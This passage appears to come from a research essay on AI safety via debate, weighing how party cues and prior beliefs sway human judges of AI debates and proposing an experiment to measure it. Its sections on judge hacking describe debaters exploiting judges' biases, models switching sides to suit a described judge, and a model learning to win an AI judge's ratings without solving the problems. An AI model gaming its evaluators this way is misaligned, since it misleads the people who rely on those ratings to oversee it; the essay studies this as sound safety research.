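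It is also unclear how deep the change went. After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked 89 other people about a different claim on the same topic. These people answered correctly 58.4 percent of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

In consultancy, judges' confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, but their accuracy did not improve. In the main debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68. After a debate, confidence was a fairly useful guide to accuracy. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent of all verdicts. Rahman and colleagues also found that debate brought confidence closer to accuracy and consultancy moved it further away. Nobody could check this on a question without a right answer. In the experiments on drilling and the DREAM Act, people became more confident in the condition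 where party mattered most and arguments least.

### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The vote was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the result after the debate to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate; they were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

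The majority vote did about as well as arithmetic predicts. If each judge is right with probability p, and the judges' errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right with probability 0.586, the average for the three debate groups, a majority vote of three independent judges is right with probability 0.628. The gain depends on the judges' errors being independent. Three Democrats who all lean toward a bill because their party supports it will usually vote the same way, so a majority vote won't correct their lean. A panel drawn from both parties might do better. Carro and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Joshua Becker and colleagues in which social influence made groups more accurate and less polarized despite their members' political biases.

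### AI judges as stand-ins for people

AI judges are cheaper than people, and a researcher could tell them to act as Democrats or Republicans, but existing results suggest that such simulations could be misleading. When the models were assigned no belief, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading the debates from Carro and colleagues (from 84.8 to 90.4 percent). Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to become less accurate (from 85.3 to 78.9 percent), though the change was just short of statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

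When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold the false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after the debate, while people who really held such a belief improved from 28 to 44 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same instructions, improved from 4 to 20 percent. Carro and colleagues suspect that the models struggled with conflicting instructions, because they were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons.

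Rahman and colleagues gave an AI judge the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics of each human judge it was imitating. The AI was more accurate than the humans, at 78.5 percent against 70.1 percent. But the descriptions did not make its verdicts on debates more like theirs. It agreed with them 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when it had no description.

### How much did the judges read?

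The transcripts were short. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate ran to about 600 words. Khan and colleagues capped their debates at 900 words. A sample debate from Rahman and colleagues has about 500 words, and their sessions took about 11 minutes, including the time judges spent writing questions. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used six-turn debates about detective stories. They expected the whole study to take 15 minutes and excluded people who read faster than 400 words a minute.

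At an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, a 600-word debate takes two and a half minutes to read and a 900-word debate takes just under four, about as long as Bullock's readers spent on his story. The two sides share that space, so each gets only 300 to 450 words, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' AI normally wrote nearly 300 in a single reply. These experiments are therefore evidence about brief debates, and a judge who reads several thousand words might respond differently.

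More rounds don't necessarily bring more information. The sample debate was about the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to COVID-19. One debater cited the same two British sources in all three rounds. The second conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first, but argued that they lose them faster. The judge first thought the claim was false but switched to true, explaining that the second debater had tried to change the subject. The claim is false according to the answer key, so the judge was counted as wrong despite following the arguments and giving a sensible reason.

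### Judge hacking

Judge hacking, in which debaters exploit a judge's biases, works only on systematic errors. Debaters can't learn to exploit random mistakes, because those help each side about equally often. Liu and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

Debaters don't always look for such weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues found that their debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two thirds of debates, and rarely used stories or appeals to empathy. But these debaters knew nothing about the human judges.

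An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested how models choose a side when they know something about the judge. The researchers gave four models 145 moral dilemmas and opinion questions and recorded which side each model took. They then described a judge whose character clashed with that view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. In one case, the model had put duty above revenge, and the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models switched sides much more often than they did without a description.

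The models had no special training in pleasing judges, but their instructions told them to win. The experiment doesn't show that switching helped them. The actual judge was another AI, which was told to be objective and did not play the character. When both sides wrote at the same time, it also chose the same answer to a given question about 85 percent of the time, regardless of which model argued for it. Its initial leaning, or the strength of one side's case, seems to have decided most verdicts.

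That complicates another of the study's findings, that models won more often when they defended their original side. Carro and colleagues see this finding as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It could also mean the judge shared the debaters' moral views and already agreed with that side. When a second AI compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's original view as clearer and more relevant.

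The judge in that study made one clearly systematic error, which was to favor whoever spoke second when debaters took turns. Researchers can prevent this by having both sides write at once and swapping the order in which the judge reads their arguments, but a judge's attachment to a party is harder to remove.

A debater's knowledge of the judge may do less harm if the opponent has it too. In the COVID-19 study, the AI judges with human characteristics were right 78.5 percent of the time when both debaters had seen a description of the judge and 77.3 percent when neither had. A party endorsement, by contrast, usually helps only one side.

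Training gives debaters more opportunity to discover a judge's errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single model trained on an AI judge's ratings of its answers to mathematics problems learned to win high ratings without solving the problems correctly. Training two models to debate can reduce this problem. But Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, also on mathematics, in which debate training improved accuracy but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge's errors. Both experiments used AI judges, so they can't show which human errors debaters would find first.

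### Political questions

Carro and colleagues left out politics because many polarized topics have no established correct answer. They mention one experiment on controversial issues with human participants, by Li Shi and colleagues in 2024. In it, AI-written debates among several characters moved participants' beliefs no more than a conventional presentation of retrieved information did, though the debates offered some protection to people with a strong tendency toward bias.

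Two newer studies deal with politics, but neither has a person judge a debate. *DeliberationBench* (2026) studied 4,088 Americans, some of whom discussed US political issues with a single AI. Of those who did, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views, but the study found no evidence that the conversations narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reconstructs arguments from the website Debate.org and puts a language model in the role of the person users try to persuade.

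None of the debate experiments with human judges varied a party cue. Carro and colleagues plan a separate study of questions without right answers, which would need measures such as bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

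## Which findings carry over to a judge of a political AI debate?

Someone who answers a survey about a bill and someone who judges an AI debate about it have different tasks. The differences don't all push in the same direction:

| | Survey reader | Debate judge | Likely effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides heard | Often one | Two, with replies | Arguments offset each other, which leaves more room for the party cue |
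| What varies | Usually the policy | Only the case for it | Information has less influence |
| Question | Do you support the bill? | Which side argued better? | The cue has less influence, if the judge can keep the two questions apart |
| Length | A sentence to about 640 words | Possibly thousands of words | Unclear |
| Instructions | Give an opinion | Find the better case, and perhaps explain why | The cue probably has less influence |
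| Reply to the cue | None | The opponent can dispute it | The cue has less influence if the objection is credible |

### What an argument can do for a fixed proposal

Bullock turned a Medicaid expansion into a cut, which debaters can't do. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) gives a better idea of what debaters can do, because everyone in its experiments judged the same proposals.

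In the first of two studies, 1,500 American partisans each considered six real state ballot measures, such as a 2024 Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting. Every measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully show some people two Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Each person also read three or four sentences arguing for or against the measure.

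When the reader's party supported a measure instead of opposing it, the reader's support rose by 11.9 percent of the scale, close to the 11 percent that Bullock found. Replacing a reason against the measure with a reason for it raised support by 5.5 percent. The party cue therefore had about twice the effect of a short argument. The measures had no strong association with either party, which probably made the cue's effect larger.

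A second study left out the parties and gave another 1,500 people four short pieces of information about each measure. Going from four unfavorable pieces to four favorable ones raised support by about 12 percent of the scale, as much as the endorsement had in the first study. That figure is partly an extrapolation, since most people saw three pieces on one side and one on the other. Still, it fits the idea that more information can influence people as much as a party cue does.

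But a debate judge hears from both sides, never just four favorable pieces of information. If each debater makes twenty good points, the judge has far more information than Little and Nunnari's participants had, but the two sides' points may nearly cancel out. Dense argument can outweigh the party endorsement only if one side has a clearly better case.

### Judging the case or judging the policy

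A judge could oppose HB 593 and still decide that its defender argued better. In principle, then, the way Democrats voted shouldn't affect the verdict, because it isn't evidence of how well a debater argued. But people have trouble separating their opinion of a bill from their judgment of the arguments about it.

*The partisan penalty* reports four studies in which 4,406 participants rated the quality of reasons for political positions. They gave lower ratings to the other party's reasons, even when the people offering them shared the participant's position. In the fourth study, the researchers put different party labels on the same reason, and participants rated it lower when it carried the other party's label. If a debate presents one AI as the Democrats' advocate, some Republicans may think less of its arguments because of that label alone.

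In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann found a related problem without any labels. Their participants rated good and bad arguments on disputed political claims. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that agreement with an argument's conclusion affected the ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did. Some of the arguments contradicted themselves, and their left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. People on each side preferred their own version.

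A debate judge sees the two cases side by side, with each debater pointing out the other's mistakes, so a weak argument should be easier to spot than it was for these participants. Nobody seems to have tested how much this helps when the judge supports a party.

The nearest real-world evidence comes from Debate.org, a website where members debated each other in writing and other members voted. For *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2019), Durmus and Cardie collected 67,315 of these debates, most with three or more rounds, and 198,759 votes. Voters recorded their own position before and after the debate, and separately said who had made the more convincing arguments. Durmus and Cardie selected debates between people with opposing ideologies and tried to predict whom each voter would favor.

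They concluded that voters' prior beliefs mattered more than the debaters' language, but their figures for debates about religion support this less clearly. Always guessing the side that won more often correctly identified who had changed a voter's mind 56.1 percent of the time. Guessing the debater who shared the voter's religious outlook raised this to 65.4 percent. Combining two simple measures of the debaters' wording, their use of personal pronouns and the positive or negative connotations of their words, also gave 65.4 percent.

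Those measures don't capture evidence or logic, so the study can't show how a better argument would have done. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because a voter who shared a debater's ideology probably agreed with much of what the debater wrote. Members' positions on prominent issues revealed whether they were liberal or conservative 92 percent of the time.

Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't remove the problem. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that language models scored a bare assertion higher than a well-made counterargument when the assertion matched beliefs the models had acquired in training. They did this even when instructed to judge only the rhetoric.

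### Length and fatigue

Researchers who run debates for human judges worry about attention. Carro and colleagues kept each turn short for this reason and gave each person only one debate. Rahman and colleagues' judges completed an average of 8.8 debates each, which took more than an hour and a half in total. A 5,000-word debate would take about 21 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

No experiment described here varies the length of a political debate for human judges. The evidence on length comes from other tasks, and most of it involves AI judges:

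- *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a weak judge of mathematics answers stayed more reliable during training when the first debater could reply to its critic. With that extra turn, training with the weak judge produced nearly as much accuracy as training with a stronger judge that saw only the criticism.
- In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), three judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals on 94 to 99 percent of questions.
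- In *MADRAG* (2026), which used debates to grade essays, a second round sharply reduced the accuracy of the grades. The researchers suspect that longer debates drift and accumulate contradictions.

More rounds can therefore help, hurt or make no difference. An AI judge doesn't get tired, so none of these results is much evidence about fatigue. People tend to find longer political arguments more persuasive, according to PsyPost's *Women liberals and the intellectually humble tend to write more persuasive political arguments*, but this is a correlation, and people who write more may also have more to say.

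A tired human judge might stop weighing the claims and side with the party, which would increase the cue's influence. Or the judge might answer more carelessly, which would reduce the influence of both the cue and the arguments. Most of Bullock's readers failed to retain all the key facts in a 640-word story. A judge who reads eight times as much won't retain every claim, so the number of claims in a transcript overstates how much information goes into the verdict.

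### Instructions and accountability

Survey participants usually have no reason to get the answer right, but a debate judge has an explicit job, and instructions can change how people do it. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports three studies with 3,000 participants in total. A brief alert that an argument might contain a fallacy helped people tell weak arguments about climate change from strong ones. Without such alerts, their prior beliefs influenced their judgments more than either logic or partisanship did.

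A debate organizer can also require judges to justify each final verdict in writing, as Rahman and colleagues did. The energy experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook suggests this helps, since people who had reason to form an accurate and defensible opinion relied less on their party. But it matters who will read the explanation. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their views to someone of unknown politics thought about the issues in more complex ways, while those who knew the other person's politics shifted toward that person's views. A judge who reports to an openly partisan supervisor might therefore follow the supervisor's party more closely than an anonymous survey participant would.

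Asking people to defend a position can also bias how they read. In their second study, Little and Nunnari assigned each participant to write an argument for or against a ballot measure. When participants learned their side after reading the information, the two sides ended up 7.1 points apart on a 100-point scale. When they learned it before reading, the gap was 11.8 points. Judges who commit early and then have to defend their choice may be in a similar position, although nobody assigned them a side. Asking for reasons only at the end avoids some of this risk.

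Party endorsements had no such effect on people who only had to evaluate the measures. In the first study, the endorsements had no more influence when people saw them before the argument than when they saw them afterward, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that knowing their party's position doesn't automatically bias how partisans read the argument. But the arguments were only three or four sentences long, and a long transcript gives partisans many more opportunities to read selectively.

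### An opponent who can answer the cue

In a survey experiment, no one challenges the party's endorsement. Suppose one side in a debate over HB 593 tells a Democratic judge that 80 of 89 House Democrats voted for the bill. The opponent can point out that nine Democrats voted against it and ask why. It can also argue that donors influenced the vote, the kind of accusation that roughly halved the effect of party endorsements across Robison's experiments. Or it can say that a vote count is not evidence of whether the bill will work.

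The first reply may be the most useful, because it makes the party look less united. In Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's experiments, people followed their party over the stronger argument only when they had read that each party was united and that the two were far apart.

*Simple Logic Warnings* suggests that an attack on the judge's party may not backfire. In its experiments, people who saw arguments in a hostile partisan context showed no more partisan bias than before. They relied less on their prior beliefs and gave lower ratings to arguments they would otherwise have favored.

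However, being able to contest a cue can also help the side with the weaker case. A debater trained to win will attack even an informative endorsement, and it can invent a corrupt motive for the endorser if the judge has no way to check. If debaters may mention the parties, the one whose position the judge's party supports will usually do so. An organizer who wants to keep party out of the verdict would do better to remove party labels from the transcript than to rely on the opposing debater to counter them.

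### How a small cue can decide a close debate

A simple model shows what happens when a judge has to turn all of this into a choice between two debaters. Debater A wins if

g(strength of A − strength of B) + c(cue) + noise > 0

Here g converts the difference between the two cases into points on the judge's opinion scale, and c is the effect of the party cue. Noise is everything else that makes verdicts differ, such as the judge's values, attention and mood.

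For an illustration, take the 0.65 points by which reversing the parties' positions moved ratings in Bullock's first experiment. The cue then adds 0.325 points to A's side if the judge's party agrees with A, and subtracts 0.325 if it agrees with B. Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. If the arguments are equally strong and the cue favors A, A wins unless the noise falls below −0.325. That is 0.19 standard deviations below zero, so A wins 57 percent of the time. The other rows follow in the same way:

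| Advantage of A's case | A wins if the cue favors A | A wins if the cue favors B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 43% |
| 0.33 points | 65% | 50% |
| 0.84 points | 75% | 62% |
| 3 points | 97% | 94% |

The second row uses the effect Little and Nunnari found when they replaced a short reason against a measure with one in favor, converted to a seven-point scale. A hostile party cue cancels an advantage of that size. The third row uses half of Bullock's 1.68-point policy effect, which is enough to make A the favorite whichever side the party backs. In the last row, the cue makes little difference.

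The arithmetic explains how information can outweigh party in a survey while party still decides close debates. A survey researcher compares the effect of a large change in information with the effect of changing the party cue. In a debate, the difference in strength between the two cases matters, and it may be small even when both are excellent. The arithmetic is not a forecast of real verdicts, because the cue's effect comes from people rating a bill and the size of the noise is an assumption.

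Close debates may also be common. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both had two copies of the same model debate each other, so neither debater was more skilled. The truth can still give one side an advantage on a factual question, but perhaps neither side has one on a question of values, such as whether Wisconsin should pass HB 593.

Using more judges from the same party makes this worse. If 101 judges vote independently and each has a 57 percent chance of choosing the party's side, the majority will choose it about 93 percent of the time. A bias that is hard to notice in one person's verdicts would then determine nearly every result. Training debaters on the panel's votes would consistently reward them for taking the party's side.

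Careful judging doesn't necessarily help either, because it can make judges follow their party more reliably as well as the better argument. Suppose judges become more consistent and the noise falls by half, to 0.875 points. With equal arguments, the side with the cue now wins 64 percent of verdicts instead of 57, because less randomness hides the cue's effect. With an advantage of 0.84 points, A wins 91 percent with the cue and 72 percent against it.

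### Two forecasts

One forecast is that a dense debate will leave the party cue with very little influence. The best argument for this is that facts can weaken the cue even when they point in opposite directions. Tappin and McKay found that policy facts did weaken it. Take the Bayesian reader from earlier, whose starting guess and party cue each have a precision of 1. If she reads ten independent arguments on each side, all with a precision of 1, the cue's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/22, even though the two sides' arguments cancel each other out. Reversing her party's position would then move her by less than 0.2 points instead of 2.

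But twenty arguments in a transcript are rarely twenty independent pieces of evidence. In the sample debate about antibodies, one debater cited the same two sources in every round. Judges also forget much of what they read. And there is no reason to expect more facts to weaken any part of the party cue's effect that comes from loyalty.

Dense information might weaken the cue's effect on opinion without weakening its effect on verdicts. If it halves the cue's effect on opinion, from 0.325 to 0.1625 points, and also halves the noise, from 1.75 to 0.875, the side with the cue wins 57 percent of evenly matched debates, the same share as before.

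The opposite forecast is that partisans will mostly vote for their party's side. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's result for united parties supports this most directly, since American parties are united on most questions people would want to debate. The ratings in *The partisan penalty* suggest that party will affect the verdict even when judges are asked who argued better. The debaters are also evenly matched, so neither side will have the large advantage in skill that might have overcome party's influence.

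This forecast relies heavily on short texts without rebuttals, and the partisans in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment did respond to arguments against their leader. A cue of ordinary size would also leave most verdicts unchanged. In the illustration with equal arguments, about 15 judges in 100 would change their verdict if the parties switched sides.

The first forecast seems more likely to hold for debates in which one side can show that the other has its facts wrong, and the second for evenly matched debates on questions of value. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, and an experiment could overturn it.

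### A direct test

The experiment would ask partisans to judge a debate about a bill. A sentence before the transcript, the party cue, would say that the judge's party supports the bill and the other party opposes it, or the reverse. The transcript would be either short or dense, making four groups in all. The debaters would never mention a party, so the researchers could change the cue without changing the arguments. As in Little and Nunnari's study, using real measures with supporters in both parties would let the researchers do this without deceiving anyone.

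Each judge would say which debater made the better case and how far they support the bill themselves. If the cue changes only the second answer, judges can separate a debater's performance from their own politics. Asking both questions shouldn't distort the results much. Hedrih reports that people rated arguments about the same whether they stated their own beliefs before or after the ratings.

The main difficulty is the number of judges. Call the difference in A's share of verdicts between the two cue conditions the *cue swing*. It is about 15 percentage points in the illustration with equal arguments. If density halves it, the researchers have to detect a change of 7.5 points. Each group's share of verdicts for A has a variance of about 0.25/n, where n is the number of verdicts in the group. The change in the swing combines four such shares, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.25/n), or 1/√n.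 An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level requires the effect to be 2.8 times its standard error:

n = (2.8 / 0.075)² ≈ 1,400

The experiment therefore needs about 1,400 independent verdicts in each of the four groups, or 5,600 in all. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants across five conditions. They calculated in their power analysis that they needed at least 200, but they assumed a much larger effect than the one this experiment is meant to detect.

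Giving each judge several debates reduces the number of judges needed by less than it seems to, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Suppose that each judge completes 8.8 debates, as Rahman and colleagues' judges did, all in the same group, and that verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1. The number of verdicts needed then rises by a factor of 1 + 7.8 × 0.1 = 1.78, to about 2,500 per group. Letting judges see several conditions would be more efficient, but they might notice that the parties keep switching sides and guess the study's purpose.

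A smaller experiment could first test whether a 15-point swing exists. It would take about 175 verdicts in each of two groups, or 350 judges with one debate each. If the cue doesn't move verdicts on short debates, there is little reason to pay for the larger study.

The larger study would also have to rule out two other reasons for a smaller swing. One is that dense transcripts might confuse people. In the model, doubling the noise halves the swing, and so does halving the cue's push. To tell these apart, the researchers could weaken one side's case in some debates, for example by removing its best evidence. If density only adds confusion, judges should notice the weaker case less often in dense transcripts, but if density weakens the cue, they should notice it at least as often.

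The other possibility is that extra length helps one side more than the other. A cue changes fewer verdicts when a debate is lopsided, so its measured effect would shrink even if the judges were just as partisan. Researchers could pretest transcripts of both kinds, short and dense, without party cues and keep those in which each side wins about half the time. Adding a long transcript with few facts would show whether any change came from the information or from the amount of reading. The debates should also cover many bills, since a result from HB 593 alone might depend on how people feel about Medicaid.
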